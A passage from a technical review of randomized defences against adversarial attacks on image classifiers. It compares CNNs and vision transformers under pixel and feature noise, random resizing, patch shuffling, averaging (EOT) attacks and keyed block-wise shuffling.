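Qin and colleagues tested the same defence harder by letting the attacker tune the probe distance and average over up to ten noise draws. On a ResNet-50, noise of 0.02 lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points. It raised Bandit's failure rate from 2% to 53.6%, but Square Attack's only from 0% to 10.1%. This suggests that the protection depends heavily on the attack, even on a single network.

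Training also affects how much noise a defender can use. After Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the ResNet-50 on noisy images, it kept a clean accuracy of 71.15% under noise of 0.05, two and a half times as strong as before. It is therefore risky to attribute a difference between two networks to their architecture alone.

If noise works by spoiling measurements, it should do little against an attacker who depends less on those measurements. Byun and colleagues tested this with Subspace Attack, which takes its search directions from substitute networks. Small noise alone did not stop it. Combining the noise with adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 42.4%.

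### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues designed random resizing and padding for CNNs in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), three years before the vision transformer. Their version resizes a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size $r$ between 299 and 330, then places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame filled with zeros. Each size allows $(332-r)^2$ positions, for a total of 12,528 patterns.

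The defence needs no training and reduces accuracy only slightly. On images that all the tested networks had classified correctly, accuracy fell to 97.3% for Inception-v3, 98.3% for a 101-layer ResNet and 99.3% for Inception-ResNet-v2.

Xie and colleagues had white-box attacks in mind rather than query attacks. A gradient attack with many small steps fits its perturbation to the exact position of every pixel, so a small shift can make it ineffective. One such attack, by Carlini and Wagner, reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3 to 0%, and random resizing and padding restored it to 96.9%. Enlarging the picture by one pixel had a similar effect. Cruder attacks that take one large step survived better, and against the strongest of them the defence raised accuracy only from 33.0% to 52.4%. The Carlini–Wagner attack was also more effective when it optimised over 21 resizing and padding patterns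 at once, reducing the defended network's accuracy to 62.9%.

The defence also hinders query attacks because it gives the image a new random size and position in each query. The difference between two scores therefore reflects the change of geometry as well as the attacker's step. Noise on the pixels causes the same problem, but the random change here is neither small nor Gaussian.

It is unclear whether noise or random resizing and padding works better for a CNN. In a test of six attacks on a ResNet-50 by Byun and colleagues, the average attack success rate was 22.5% with random resizing and padding and 10.0% with noise. Resizing and padding also gave lower clean accuracy (74.26%). Gu and colleagues found the reverse with Square Attack, but their pixel noise lowered the ResNet-50's clean accuracy by only 0.07 points, so it was probably weaker.

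### Noise inside the network

Nguyen and colleagues instead add the noise to activations (hidden features). They also derive an approximate formula for how often the noise misleads the attacker. The main results of Qin and colleagues, by contrast, are upper bounds on how much the noise can hinder an attack, so they don't guarantee that it hinders the attack at all.

The early part of the network, $h$, turns the image into features, and the later part turns the features into scores. The defender adds Gaussian noise of size $\nu$ to the features, and the attacker tries a Gaussian step $\mu u$ on the image. The true change in the margin $m$ is about $\mu\,\nabla_x m\cdot u$, where $\nabla_x m$ is the margin's gradient with respect to the image. The attacker measures this change plus an error of $\nu\,\nabla_h m\cdot(v_1-v_2)$, where $\nabla_h m$ is the gradient with respect to the features and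 $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the noise draws in the two queries the attacker compares.

The attacker moves the wrong way when the error has the opposite sign to the true change and is larger. Both quantities are Gaussian, so their ratio follows a known distribution, the Cauchy distribution. The chance of a wrong move is then

$$P \approx \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{R}, \qquad R = \frac{2\nu^2}{\mu^2}\cdot\frac{\|\nabla_h m\|^2}{\|\nabla_x m\|^2}$$

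The ratio $\nu^2/\mu^2$ compares the variance of the defence noise with that of the attacker's step, and the coefficient 2 comes from the noise in both queries. The second fraction compares the margin's sensitivity to the features with its sensitivity to the pixels. Noise at a sensitive layer changes the score a lot, and a steep gradient at the input gives the attacker a clear signal.

The attacker makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time when $R=1$ and about 40% of the time when $R=9$. This error rate never exceeds one half, because an attacker with useless measurements can still guess between the two options at random. Beyond a certain point, more noise therefore lowers the model's accuracy and adds little protection.

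When the noise is added to the pixels, the features are the image itself, so the two gradients are identical and the formula reduces to $R = 2\nu^2/\mu^2$, which does not depend on the architecture. Two networks with the same input noise should therefore mislead the attacker equally often, and one can gain more than the other only by tolerating more noise or by being harder to attack in the first place.

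The defender can also add noise to the logits, the raw class scores at the network's output. The margin is equally sensitive to the logits in every network, so differences in protection between networks depend only on the gradient at the input. If a network's scores change slowly as the image changes, the attacker has a weaker signal to measure and the noise protects the network more.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by the same random number, which changes the confidence scores but not the predicted class. The defence therefore leaves clean accuracy unchanged and can be applied to the output of any classifier. For the same reason, it gives no protection against decision-based attacks.

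### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that the margin changes linearly over the distances involved, so it applies only when both the noise and the attacker's step are small. Nguyen and colleagues found that the approximation error was small for a ViT on ImageNet. They also assume that the attacker's steps are Gaussian, which is true of NES but not of Square Attack, which perturbs the image in square blocks.

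Another assumption is that the noise averages out, leaving the network's expected output equal to its output without noise. This is not true of non-linear functions in general. Byun and colleagues give the example of a function that sums the squares of its inputs. Its value is 0 for an all-zero image of the standard size, but adding noise of 0.01 to each of the image's 150,528 numbers raises the expected value to about 15. Trained classifiers seem to come closer to satisfying the assumption. Nguyen and colleagues found that noise lowered the average accuracy of VGG19 on CIFAR-10 only from 96.28% to 95.91%.

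The formula doesn't cover patch permutation, because moving a patch is a large change and the shuffled images don't average out to the original. The general argument may still apply, since shuffling makes the scores fluctuate from query to query. If so, shuffling should disturb an attack on a ResNet too, and the failure Gu and colleagues reported would come from reduced accuracy on clean images.

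Experiments only partly support the formula. Nguyen and colleagues added the same amount of noise to different layers of a ViT and attacked it on CIFAR-10 with Square Attack. Robust accuracy was 77.3% with noise in layer 1, which had the largest gradient, and fell steadily to 48.3% with noise in layer 11, which had the smallest. VGG19 did not follow this pattern. Layer 15 had the second-largest gradient of the four layers tested, but adding noise there gave the lowest robust accuracy.

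The ViT result also reverses when clean accuracy is held roughly equal. When the noise was adjusted so that it reduced clean accuracy by about 4% at each layer, layer 1 gave 67.5% and layer 11 gave 78.0%. Late layers respond less to a given amount of noise, so the defender can add more there.

### Results for four architectures

The earlier results from Nguyen and colleagues come from a larger comparison of two CNNs and two transformers, with 1,000 images from each dataset. The target drop in clean accuracy was about 2% on ImageNet and 4% on CIFAR-10. Each pair in the table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, after 10,000 queries, first with noise on the pixels and then with noise on hidden features.

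| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Square Attack | NES | SignHunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | VGG19 | 2.8 / 3.0 | 17.8 / 22.2 | 11.5 / 28.4 | 27.1 / 32.8 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 1.9 / 1.9 | 39.8 / 41.5 | 41.5 / 40.6 | 47.2 / 49.3 |
| ImageNet | ViT | 2.1 / 2.0 | 60.9 / 62.9 | 59.2 / 58.1 | 52.7 / 55.3 |
| ImageNet | DeiT | 2.4 / 2.2 | 66.0 / 69.0 | 67.1 / 65.3 | 64.3 / 64.3 |
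| CIFAR-10 | VGG19 | 2.8 / 2.7 | 39.8 / 62.8 | 68.4 / 80.1 | 26.8 / 46.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 4.2 / 4.2 | 54.8 / 53.4 | 85.0 / 83.9 | 29.8 / 35.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 4.5 / 4.5 | 61.1 / 65.6 | 85.5 / 85.3 | 32.2 / 43.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeiT | 3.6 / 3.5 | 68.8 / 66.1 | 87.7 / 87.6 | 38.5 / 40.4 |

Noise raises every network's accuracy in every column. Without a defence, no network kept more than 0.2% accuracy against Square Attack or 0.4% against SignHunt. NES, a weaker attack, left undefended networks with 0.0% to 7.3% accuracy on ImageNet and 16.6% to 43.6% on CIFAR-10.

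DeiT, a transformer, has the highest robust accuracy in every comparison except SignHunt on CIFAR-10 with feature noise. ViT, also a transformer, comes second in all 12.

The sizes of the gaps are much less regular. On ImageNet the transformers lead by a wide margin, but on CIFAR-10 several gaps could be due to chance, which can move each figure by about 1.5 points either way. The two CNNs also differ greatly. With feature noise and Square Attack on ImageNet, ResNet50 beats VGG19 by 19.3 points, and ViT beats ResNet50 by 21.4. The choice between filters and attention is therefore not the only cause of these differences.

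The accuracy losses are also less equal than their targets. VGG19 lost the most accuracy on ImageNet and still came last, so matching the losses exactly would probably widen its gap. On CIFAR-10 it lost the least, so a closer match might have helped it.

Part of the transformers' lead may have existed before any noise was added. After only 1,000 queries on ImageNet, the NES attack had reduced the accuracy of the undefended VGG19 to 19.6%, ResNet50 to 36.2%, ViT to 45.7% and DeiT to 46.7%. The defended networks ranked in the same order. Noise slows an attack, so if a network already takes longer to defeat, the test may end before the attack succeeds.

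Transformers' lead under Square Attack may come partly from the attack itself. According to *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026), Square Attack's starting pattern is highly optimised for CNNs and doesn't work well on transformers. On a ViT-B/16, a rival attack needed significantly fewer queries than Square Attack for the median image. This can't explain the whole lead, because the models rank in the same order under NES and SignHunt on ImageNet.

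Under decision-based attacks, the gap between the architectures is also wider on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Against RayS, which searches for the direction in which the class boundary is nearest, ViT with feature noise kept 41.0% accuracy on ImageNet and VGG19 kept 10.0%. On CIFAR-10, ViT kept 17.5% and VGG19 kept 15.4%.

All these results use the lenient majority standard, which counts an attack as successful only if the model answers most of nine repeated queries wrongly. When Nguyen and colleagues counted a single wrong answer as success, the ViT's robust accuracy under Square Attack fell from 60.2% to 44.8%, with feature noise that lowered clean accuracy by about 1%.

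The evidence therefore contradicts the view that architecture makes no difference, but it fits the weaker claim that architecture affects robustness through sensitivity and tolerance to noise. A direct test would measure how much noise each network tolerates and check whether this predicts its robust accuracy.

### What "model-agnostic" means in MOAT

*MOAT* similarly claims generality for its defence of transformers that use token pruning, which saves computation by dropping tokens that seem unimportant. The attacker perturbs the image so that the network keeps more tokens and wastes computation, even if the label stays correct.

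*MOAT* changes the image before it reaches the network. It first resizes it by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, then crops or pads it to its original size. A median filter then replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, which removes isolated extreme values. Finally, JPEG compression discards fine detail.

On DeiT-Small, pruning reduced the work per image from 4.54 to 3.12 billion operations. The attack raised it to 3.98 billion, and the defence lowered it to 3.26 billion. However, the defence also reduced clean accuracy from 83.5% to 76.5% on DeiT-Small and from 79.0% to 67.4% on DeiT-Tiny, far more than the losses in the noise experiments.

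"Model-agnostic" here means the defender doesn't have to modify or retrain the network. The test covered only DeiT-Tiny and DeiT-Small, two sizes of the same transformer, with one pruning method, one attack and 500 ImageNet images. It included no CNN, so it can't show that the defence works equally well on all architectures.

This test is also weak evidence that randomness works by spoiling the attacker's measurements. The attacker knew the network and computed gradients directly, so the attack did not depend on comparisons that noise could spoil. Only the resizing is random, while the median filter and JPEG compression remove parts of the perturbation in the same way every time. The attack succeeded between 15.4% and 32.1% of the time against each of the three steps alone, compared with 7.5% against the full sequence. *MOAT* discusses an attacker who knows about the defence and averages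 over the resizing, but reports no experiment with one.

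## The view that the protection fails once the attacker averages

If a random defence works by making the attacker's measurements noisy, the attacker can repeat each measurement and take the average, which reduces the random errors while preserving the effect of the perturbation. On this view, random defences slow attacks on both CNNs and transformers, but an attacker who repeats the measurements enough times can still find an adversarial example.

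### Expectation over transformation

The standard averaging attack is expectation over transformation (EOT), from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). EOT was originally designed to make adversarial images that still work when the viewpoint changes. A random defence also transforms the image before the network classifies it, so the same method applies.

An ordinary white-box attack maximises the loss of one fixed network. EOT maximises the average loss over the defender's random changes:

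$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(\theta,\, t(x+\delta),\, y)\big]$$

Here $T$ is the distribution of random changes and $t$ is a single draw from it. The attacker has to know $T$ but not the draws that the defender will make. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from $m$ draws:

$$\nabla_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}[L] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_\delta L(\theta,\, t_j(x+\delta),\, y)$$

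At every step the attacker draws $m$ new random versions of the picture, computes a gradient for each, and moves along the average. If the randomness is inside the network, the attacker draws versions of the network instead. An attacker who can only query the model has no gradients, but can submit the same image several times and average the scores.

### Random resizing and padding under the averaging attack

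In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried EOT on random defences. They examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference that were supposed to withstand white-box attacks. Of the seven that relied on making gradients useless to the attacker, they broke six completely and one partially.

Random resizing and padding was one of the six defences. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the strongest attack still left Inception-v3 with 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. They had considered attacking over a larger set of patterns but dismissed this as computationally impossible. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0.0% while changing each pixel by at most 0.031, even though an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

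Xie and colleagues had also optimised over several patterns at once, but they used a fixed set of 21, and the perturbation overfitted to that set. EOT avoids this by drawing new patterns at each step. It doesn't need to cover all 12,528 patterns, because the accuracy of an average depends on the number of draws and on how much the gradients differ, not on how many patterns exist. For the same reason, the $2^{96}$ combinations in ReiT and the 19,110 ways to swap two patches are not obstacles in themselves.

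Stochastic activation pruning, another of the broken defences, is closer to the token methods. It randomly sets some of a CNN's activations to zero in every layer, so it would count as non-additive randomness in the model under Gu and colleagues' taxonomy. It had been tested only against single-step gradient attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with an attack that averaged over ten random draws per step. Non-additive randomness is therefore not always immune to averaging, although this defence drops values rather than moving them.

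### Attacks that succeed without averaging

Later work suggests that many of these defences were even weaker than the EOT results implied. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated five published attacks with only one draw per step, and otherwise changed only the number of steps and the step size.

| Defence | Gradients used with averaging | Attack success | Gradients used without averaging | Attack success |
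|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activations | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detection by added noise | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Discontinuous activations are not random, but the published attack on them had relied on averaging, so Gao and colleagues included them.

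Their explanation is that a gradient attack with many small steps already averages over the randomness, because each step uses a new random draw and the errors partly cancel as the perturbation builds up. Explicitly averaging several draws at each step helped the attack only when the randomness was strong. On ImageNet, Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the input of a ResNet-50 trained on such noise. With 1,000 gradient computations, an attack aiming for one particular wrong label succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of ten draws each, and 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps of one draw each.

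Patch permutation therefore looks vulnerable to white-box attacks. Gu and colleagues moved at most 10% of the patches, which is probably closer to the weak randomness in the table than to heavy noise, so an ordinary gradient attack with enough small steps might defeat it. But this is an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues tested only CNNs.

### Why tolerance of the random change can remove the protection

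Gao and colleagues also argue that random defences have a built-in conflict. A classifier $F$ is invariant to the defence if

$$F(t(x)) = F(x)$$

for every input $x$ and every draw $t$. An attacker facing an invariant classifier can ignore the defence, because any perturbation that fools $F$ also fools the defended version. Yet the defender wants the classifier to be right about ordinary images whatever the draw, and usually trains it on randomly changed images to achieve this. The training makes the classifier more invariant, so it should also weaken the protection.

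They prove this for a simple case in which each input is a single number. The two classes follow normal distributions centred on −1 and +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier goes by the sign of the input. The attacker can shift the input by up to 1. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* works out the results:

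| Version | Clean accuracy | Attack failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Random number added, boundary adjusted to it | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| As above, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% |

The random number makes the attack fail more often but lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Adjusting the boundary recovers some of that accuracy and reduces the protection. A majority vote over many draws removes the remaining randomness, which restores the original classifier and its vulnerability to the attack.

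The defence is even less useful than it looks in the table. Gao and colleagues call the last column "robust accuracy", but robust accuracy over all inputs is the product of the two columns, which is 50% in every row. In this example, the defence gives no net increase in the number of inputs classified correctly under attack. The attack fails more often only because the defended classifier already misclassifies many of the vulnerable inputs before the attack.

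The example favours their argument because the added number has a mean of 1, which pushes inputs towards one class. Shuffling patches does not systematically push inputs in any direction. Experiments on real networks also support the argument, though less cleanly. Gao and colleagues applied up to six random transformations to the input images of a ResNet-34 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Fine-tuning on transformed images raised the network's clean accuracy above 90%, but attacks then succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

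Some protection remained with Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.25, fine-tuning a ResNet-110 raised clean accuracy from 14.7% to 77.9% and the success rate of a targeted attack from 1.1% to 29.5%. The 1.1% rate means little, because a network with 14.7% accuracy on ten classes is barely better than guessing, but 29.5% is still fairly low for a white-box attack. Training on noise probably makes the network less sensitive to small changes, and that benefit would remain if the defender stopped adding noise.

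### What invariance implies for a shuffled transformer

A transformer without position embeddings is invariant to patch shuffling, so shuffling can't protect it. An ordinary ViT is less tolerant, but ViT-small still lost no measurable clean accuracy when its patches were shuffled. On Gao and colleagues' argument, this is a reason to doubt the defence, because a shuffle that rarely changes the predicted label of an ordinary image may rarely change that of an attacked one either.

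The argument is inconclusive because it concerns labels, while a score-based attacker relies on scores. A shuffle can change the scores enough to mislead the attacker without changing the label. Random logit scaling, an extreme case, never changes the label but still obstructs score-based attacks. Shuffling can therefore protect a model that tolerates it against an attacker who can't average.

A network could also be invariant on ordinary images but not on attacked ones. Gao and colleagues mention this as a goal for future defences. Patch permutation would achieve it if a light shuffle left the photograph recognisable but broke up the perturbation. That depends on whether the parts of a perturbation still work after being moved.

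One result from Gu and colleagues seems to contradict the trade-off. Fine-tuning ViT-small with the randomness switched on should have made it more invariant and easier to attack, but the attack failed more often than before. This is probably because a fine-tuned network can tolerate more randomness before losing accuracy, so the defender can use a stronger setting. Gu and colleagues don't state how strong the setting was. Their attack also ran for only 100 iterations, and Gao and colleagues accept that random defences help against attackers with few queries and little knowledge of the defence.

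There is some evidence that teaching a transformer to tolerate heavy shuffling has drawbacks. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) describes a ViT-B/16 trained entirely on images with shuffled patches, labelled as if they were intact. The network had to use features that survive shuffling, which were useful for classification, but relying on them made it less robust. The study is mainly about unusual and corrupted photographs, not attacks, and its images were shuffled far more thoroughly than those of Gu and colleagues.

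### How many queries averaging takes

A query attacker pays for every draw, and a simple calculation shows how fast the bill grows. Suppose the attacker compares two images whose true losses differ by $d$, and the defence gives each query an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the attacker averages $n$ queries for each image, the measured difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The chance of picking the wrong image is

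$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Let the true difference be a tenth of the error on one query, so $d/\sigma = 0.1$. With one query per image, the attacker errs 47% of the time, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. To reduce this to 5%, the expression in brackets must equal −1.645, which gives

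$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.645}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 541$$

One comparison then takes about 1,082 queries, and 100 comparisons take about 108,000.

The number of queries the attacker needs grows with the square of $\sigma/d$. If the true difference $d$ were half the error on one query, $\sigma$, instead of a tenth, about 22 queries per image would be enough, or roughly 4,300 for 100 comparisons. A defender who makes the scores fluctuate ten times as much forces the attacker to make a hundred times as many queries, as long as the network can still classify ordinary images.

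Real attackers can often manage with fewer queries. An attack can make progress without being right 95% of the time, as long as its right moves outnumber its wrong ones. Attackers can also reuse measurements of the current image, or try larger changes that produce larger differences. A white-box attacker needs no queries, because they can make the random draws on a private copy of the network.

Whether 108,000 queries is a lot depends on the setting. It is more than a hundred times NIST's typical figure for recent query attacks, which matters if the attacker pays per query or the operator watches for long runs of similar images. But by Carlini and colleagues' 2019 figure, query attacks could need about as many queries even without such a defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defence is no more robust if it only makes an attack ten times slower. That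 standard is reasonable when the attacker has a private copy of the network, but too strict when the defender can count or limit the attacker's queries.

In either case, adversarial examples still exist despite the defence. An attacker who does the computation needed to average over the random draws gets an image that fools the network on most future draws.

### Query attacks that average

Nguyen and colleagues tested averaging on two CNNs with random noise. Their attacker submitted each image ten times and used the mean score. The table compares robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 without and with averaging. The attacker had about 10,000 queries in both cases, so it could make only a tenth as many updates when averaging.

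| Network and place of noise | Square Attack | SignHunt | NES |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, pixels | 27.1 → 3.2 | 21.8 → 7.6 | 58.0 → 78.8 |
| VGG19, features | 58.4 → 23.1 | 42.4 → 17.0 | 77.9 → 86.0 |
| ResNet50, pixels | 48.8 → 13.3 | 26.0 → 9.4 | 85.4 → 90.7 |
| ResNet50, features | 52.8 → 21.1 | 30.6 → 11.3 | 86.2 → 90.4 |

The noise settings for ResNet50 differed slightly between the two tests. Clean accuracy was about 96.0% in the test without averaging and 95.3% in the test with it, so the attacker who averaged probably faced slightly more noise.

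Averaging made Square Attack and SignHunt much stronger for the same number of queries, but it made NES weaker. NES already combines measurements from many random directions, so repeating each measurement uses queries that could have gone to new directions or further steps. An evaluation should therefore test each attack with and without averaging.

Nguyen and colleagues ran this test only on CNNs. In their main comparison, they measured the large lead of ViT and DeiT only against attacks without averaging. The lead may well remain under averaging, since transformers might be harder to attack for other reasons, but the published figures can't confirm that.

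A newer test by Dashtbani and colleagues is also limited to a CNN. They ran Square Attack on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 images, keeping the number of iterations at 1,000, so an attacker who averaged ten queries at a time could make up to 10,000. Averaging raised the attack's success rate from 56.8% to 82.7% against faint pixel noise and from 58.9% to 71.6% against feature noise. It also raised the average number of queries in a successful attack on the pixel-noise defence from 48 to 1,829.

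Random logit scaling, the defence Dashtbani and colleagues propose, did better. Averaging raised the attack's success rate against its widest setting only from 36.3% to 42.5%. They concede that an attacker with enough repeated queries could still cancel the randomness. Averaging is also probably not the best attack on this defence. Multiplying all logits by the same number leaves the ratios between them unchanged, so an attacker who knows the method could use the ratios and might not need to average.

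### The reply from Gu and colleagues

Gu and colleagues gave two untested reasons why averaging should not work well against their defences: it takes too many queries, and the estimated gradients stay wrong because the network is highly non-linear.

The point about extra queries is partly right, as the calculation and the NES results show. But Square Attack, which Gu and colleagues used for their main results, was among the attacks that benefited from averaging at an equal number of queries. Their limit of 100 iterations is also too low to allow averaging. An attacker with 10,000 queries could average 50 per image and still make about 100 comparisons.

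The point about non-linearity is weaker, because EOT can swap the gradient and the average even when the network is non-linear. For any given shuffle, a ViT's scores are a smooth function of the pixels, so the attacker can compute the exact gradient for each of many shuffles and average them. Non-linearity does make the average output over shuffles differ from the output of the unshuffled network, but this doesn't hinder the attacker, who is targeting the shuffled network.

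Averaging could still fail if the gradients for different shuffles point in such different directions that no single small perturbation works for most of them. The defended network would then be robust, not just hard to evaluate. Gradients seem unlikely to differ this much when the defender moves 1% to 10% of the patches, because at least 90% of the image stays in place on every draw. It is more plausible for heavier shuffles, but those would also reduce clean accuracy more.

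Gu and colleagues found that their defences stopped HopSkipJump much less often than they stopped Square Attack. This may be because HopSkipJump does some averaging by design, using at least 100 queries for each gradient estimate in their tests. But the two attacks differ in many other ways that could also explain the result.

### Standards for evaluating a random defence

Researchers don't fully agree on what an averaging attack should aim at. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that the fair target is the average classifier,

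$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t}[f(t(x))]$$

which gives a fixed answer for each image even though each draw is random. An evaluator should then average over enough draws to approximate $F$ closely before declaring that an attack has worked. Attackers in earlier studies typically used 10 to 30 draws, which may be too few. With too few draws, an image might count as adversarial only because the defence had bad luck.

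*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) raises a different problem with EOT. The attacker never optimises against the draw that decides the outcome, because the defender makes a new draw when the finished image arrives. In this respect, EOT resembles a transfer attack. The study looked at defences that clean an image with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise in steps. For these defences, averaged gradients matched the gradient for the deciding draw only slightly better than gradients from a single unrelated draw did. A failed EOT attack is therefore weak evidence that a network is robust. However, if an attack counts as successful only when it works on most draws, as in the definition by Nguyen and colleagues, the attacker has no reason to fit the perturbation to one particular draw.

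As a control, Lucas and colleagues suggest fixing the random seed and attacking the resulting deterministic defence. Two of the three defences they tested this way were about as robust without randomness. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise on each query, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two patterns used in turn. Three patterns matched the fully random version. An attacker could easily average over three patterns, so the 21 points gained from randomness may reflect a poorly adapted attack more than real robustness.

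*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which reviews attempts to break published defences, concludes that randomness rarely helps unless the defence depends on it in a principled way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists warning signs that an evaluation has used too weak an attack, such as query attacks doing better than white-box attacks, or the attack sometimes failing even with no limit on the perturbation.

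### Newer evaluations and a fair test of patch permutation

*DRIFT* (2025) tests a defence based on random filtering of the image on two CNNs (ResNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and two transformers (DeiT-S and ViT-B/16). The attacker averaged over random draws and used smooth substitutes for operations without a usable gradient. With changes limited to 4/255 per pixel, ResNet-v2 kept an accuracy of 60.19% under PGD and 58.73% under AutoAttack, and *DRIFT* reports strong robustness for the transformers as well. If these results hold, averaging does not defeat every random defence. But they come from the designers' own attack, which took only 40 steps. The five published averaging attacks that Gao and colleagues re-examined took between 100 and 1,000 steps, so a longer attack on *DRIFT* might lower accuracy further.

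Averaging was more damaging in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), which uses large pretrained image networks to find faulty products in photographs. The defence shifts each image by a random amount. Without an attack, the model ranked a faulty item above a sound one 97.7% of the time on one dataset (chance is 50%). Ordinary PGD reduced this to 76.2%, and an attack that averaged over ten shifts per step reduced it to 67.1%. Averaging was the strongest attack on two of the three datasets and slightly weaker than PGD on the third.

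Neither study shuffled patches. As of December 2026, no published work seems to have tested patch permutation on a ViT against an attacker who averages. The nearest result is for ReiT, from a test in which the attacker averaged over only two draws per step.

A fair white-box test would run PGD on the shuffled ViT and average the gradient over several permutations at each step. The evaluator would increase the number of permutations and steps until the attack stopped improving, then test each finished image on hundreds of new shuffles. It would also make sense to run PGD with one permutation per step and many small steps, since that was enough to break most of the defences Gao and colleagues examined.

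The evaluator should allow query attacks at least 10,000 queries and try different ways of dividing them between repeated measurements and new steps. Running the same attacks on a ViT with one fixed shuffle would show how much of the protection comes from the randomness. To compare architectures, the evaluator would also have to shuffle patches for a ResNet and choose the amount of shuffling so that both networks lose the same amount of clean accuracy.

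## Fixed secret permutations as a reply to averaging

An averaging attack works because the attacker can imitate the defender's random draws. A defender could instead generate one random permutation from a secret number, called the key, and apply it to every image. An attacker who knows the method but not the key has no random draws to average over and can only guess the permutation.

### Shuffling pixel values inside small blocks

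*Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) introduced keyed block-wise shuffling as a defence against adversarial examples. This method reorders the values inside each square of the image but leaves the squares in place, whereas patch permutation moves whole squares. AprilPyone and Kiya tested block-wise shuffling on CNNs against a wider range of attacks in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020).

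The defender cuts the image into blocks of $M$ by $M$ pixels and writes each block $b$ as a list of its $3M^2$ colour values. The key generates one random order $v$ of the positions in this list, and the shuffled block is

$$b'(k) = b(v_k)$$

Every block gets the same reordering. The defender trains the network on shuffled images, and in use the system shuffles each incoming image, including any perturbation in it, with the same key. With $M=4$, a block has 48 values, which can be ordered in about $10^{61}$ ways.

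Shuffling pixels within blocks preserves the overall layout of the picture. An older keyed method shuffled pixels across the whole image, and in AprilPyone and Kiya's comparison its clean accuracy was only 65.16% on CIFAR-10 and 9.99% on ImageNet. Block-wise shuffling reduced a ResNet18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 much less, at least with small blocks. It fell from 95.45% to 94.45% with $M=2$, 91.84% with $M=4$, 85.12% with $M=8$ and 76.22% with $M=16$. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so $M=16$ divides them into just four blocks.

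With $M=4$ and a limit of 8/255 per pixel, PGD succeeded on 3.3% of the images that the keyed network had classified correctly. The attacker knew the method and the network's weights but had to guess the key. Averaging gradients over 30 guessed keys lowered the success rate to 1.7%. This is expected because the network works properly only with the true key, and averaging over wrong keys gives the attacker little information about that key.

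AprilPyone and Kiya also assumed that the attacker never sees the network's output under the true key, so their black-box attackers could query the network only with keys of their own. This is a strong assumption for a self-driving car or an online service that holds the key itself, since anyone who submits a picture sees the result under the true key.

### Why a vision transformer can absorb the shuffle

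If the blocks match the image patches, a ViT can cancel the shuffle exactly by reordering the columns of its linear embedding matrix.

Let $x$ be the list of pixel values in a patch, $E$ the embedding matrix and $P$ the permutation matrix that the key generates. The shuffled patch is $Px$. If the defender replaces $E$ with $EP^\top$, the resulting token is

$$(EP^\top)(Px) = E(P^\top P)x = Ex$$

because $P^\top P = I$. Every token is the same as before, so the rest of the network computes the same scores and clean accuracy doesn't change.

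Robustness doesn't change either. If $f$ is the plain network and $g$ is the keyed system, including its shuffling step, then $g(x)=f(x)$ for every image $x$, including attacked images $x+\delta$. An attacker who has $f$ can therefore compute $\delta$ on it and use the same $\delta$ against $g$ without learning the key.

Kiya, Iijima and colleagues (2022), in *Image and Model Transformation with Secret Key for Vision Transformer*, used this equivalence to protect private images and to make stolen models useless. They rearranged a trained ViT's embedding matrix to match the key, with no further training. The rearranged network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images shuffled with the key was 99.03%, the same as the original network's on unshuffled images. On unshuffled images, the rearranged network scored 9.06%, about the same as guessing. They didn't test adversarial examples, but the equation shows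 that the key would not protect against perturbations made on the original network.

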